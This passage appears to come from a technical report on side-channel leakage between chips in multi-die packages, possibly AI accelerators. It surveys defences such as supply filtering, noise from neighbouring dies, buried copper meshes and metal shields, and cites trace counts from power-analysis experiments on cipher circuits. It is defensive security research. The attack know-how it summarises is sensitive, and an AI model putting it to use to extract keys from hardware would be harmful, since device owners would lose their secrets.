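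Another approach is to filter the power supply. *Backside metal defends against IR drop and side-channel attacks* (Edwards, 2020) describes a design from Purdue University, Georgia Tech and Intel in which on-chip regulators separate a cipher circuit from the main power grid and add noise to the wires that an attacker could probe. A different method uses capacitors to keep the current steady. *Improving power analysis attack resistance using intrinsic noise in 3D ICs* (Zhang, Dofe and Yu, 2020) cites a version that raised a cipher circuit's power use by 33 per cent.

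Filtering could work well against a neighbouring die, because it reduces the signal before the signal reaches the shared supply. But a compute die may draw a thousand amperes, far more than a tiny cipher circuit. At that current, a regulator that lowered the voltage by only 50 millivolts would give off 50 watts of heat.

### Whether neighbouring dies hide the signal

Other dies in a package add noise to the shared supply, which could protect a die under attack without any special design. Zhang and colleagues tested this by simulating a stack of three dies with a small part of AES on the middle one. An attacker needed 900 traces to find a key byte when the circuit was on a single die and 1,500 when it was in the stack, even though the other two dies were idle. The attack generally progressed more slowly when the other dies were active. The effect was small compared with that of the capacitors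 in the experiment by Schellenberg and colleagues.

Zhang and colleagues then strengthened the effect by powering four parts of the circuit from different vertical connections, whose voltages fluctuate differently. With 1,000 traces, an attacker would have to try about 99 values before reaching the right one, compared with 11 in the ordinary stack and about 128 by guessing. However, this arrangement slowed the circuit by 35 to 39 per cent.

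Monta and colleagues tested whether noise from neighbouring chips hides the leak from one chip. They built two modules from the same type of cipher chip, one with four chips side by side and one with four in a stack, and measured the leak at the supply terminals on the circuit board. It was clearest when the other three chips were idle. Turning on a second chip made the leak harder to detect, especially in the stack, but turning on the third and fourth made no significant difference. They conclude that this noise is not a complete defence.

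With the probe directly above the chips, noise from the other chips helped only when they were stacked. The researchers think this is because the fields of side-by-side chips do not add up above any one of them, and because the power wiring inside those chips is only weakly connected. If that is also true of AI packages, a side-by-side neighbour would receive a weaker signal than a stacked one. But the modules used a plastic interposer and 130-nanometre chips, so the connection between AI dies could be stronger.

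Halder and Ray argue the opposite, that sharing tight power rails makes power analysis easier. Both views can be right because the effect depends on where the observer is. The other dies mostly add noise for someone measuring from outside the package. Close integration shortens the signal's path to an attacker on one of those dies, as in the simulated attack by Di Natale and colleagues. The attacker can also keep their own die quiet, which removes some of the noise.

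Noise from other dies protects the victim die best when those dies share its power supply and do unrelated work. But the dies in an AI package often run parts of the same model. If two of them multiply the same weight by different inputs at the same time, they could strengthen that weight's signal, as batching does.

### Metal in and around the package

The Kobe University researchers also developed a copper mesh buried in the back of each chip. The mesh carries supply current with little resistance and acts as a capacitor, without taking up space on the front. Monta reports that it reduced voltage fluctuations by 59 per cent in a stack of four cipher chips. At the board's supply terminals, detecting a leak took 14 times as many traces as with an ordinary single chip. The thesis describes this as suppressing the leakage by a factor of 14, but the number of traces needed rises with the inverse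 square of the signal strength, so the signal was only about 3.7 times weaker.

The mesh was much less useful against a probe above the chips. A single chip with the mesh leaked more than one without it, because the probe was right next to metal that carried the supply current. With four chips in the stack, the leak was about as hard to detect as with one ordinary chip.

A steadier supply should also give a neighbouring chip less to detect, but the leakage tests all used a probe outside the stack. Each chip had a monitor that could record its own supply voltage in steps of less than a millivolt. Mustafa and Köse suggested that a chiplet might be able to sense its neighbours with such a monitor.

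A separate metal shield worked better against the probe. When the researchers covered a single chip with an aluminium sheet held at a steady voltage, they detected no leak with 20,000 inputs. Mohammadi and colleagues write that shields and filters, which are common in military and industrial equipment, barely slow a chip but add area and cost. An attacker with physical access may be able to remove the shield, although Edwards points out that a device could detect the removal and block startup.

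A shield around the package does not stop a die inside it from sensing the victim's field or the shared supply. Designers could put metal between the dies but would have to leave gaps for the connections, and thin metal blocks only magnetic fields that change quickly. About 2 micrometres of copper weakens a field at one gigahertz by roughly 60 per cent. At one megahertz, the same reduction takes about 66 micrometres, slightly more than the height of the vertical connections through each die in the stack that Zhang and colleagues modelled.
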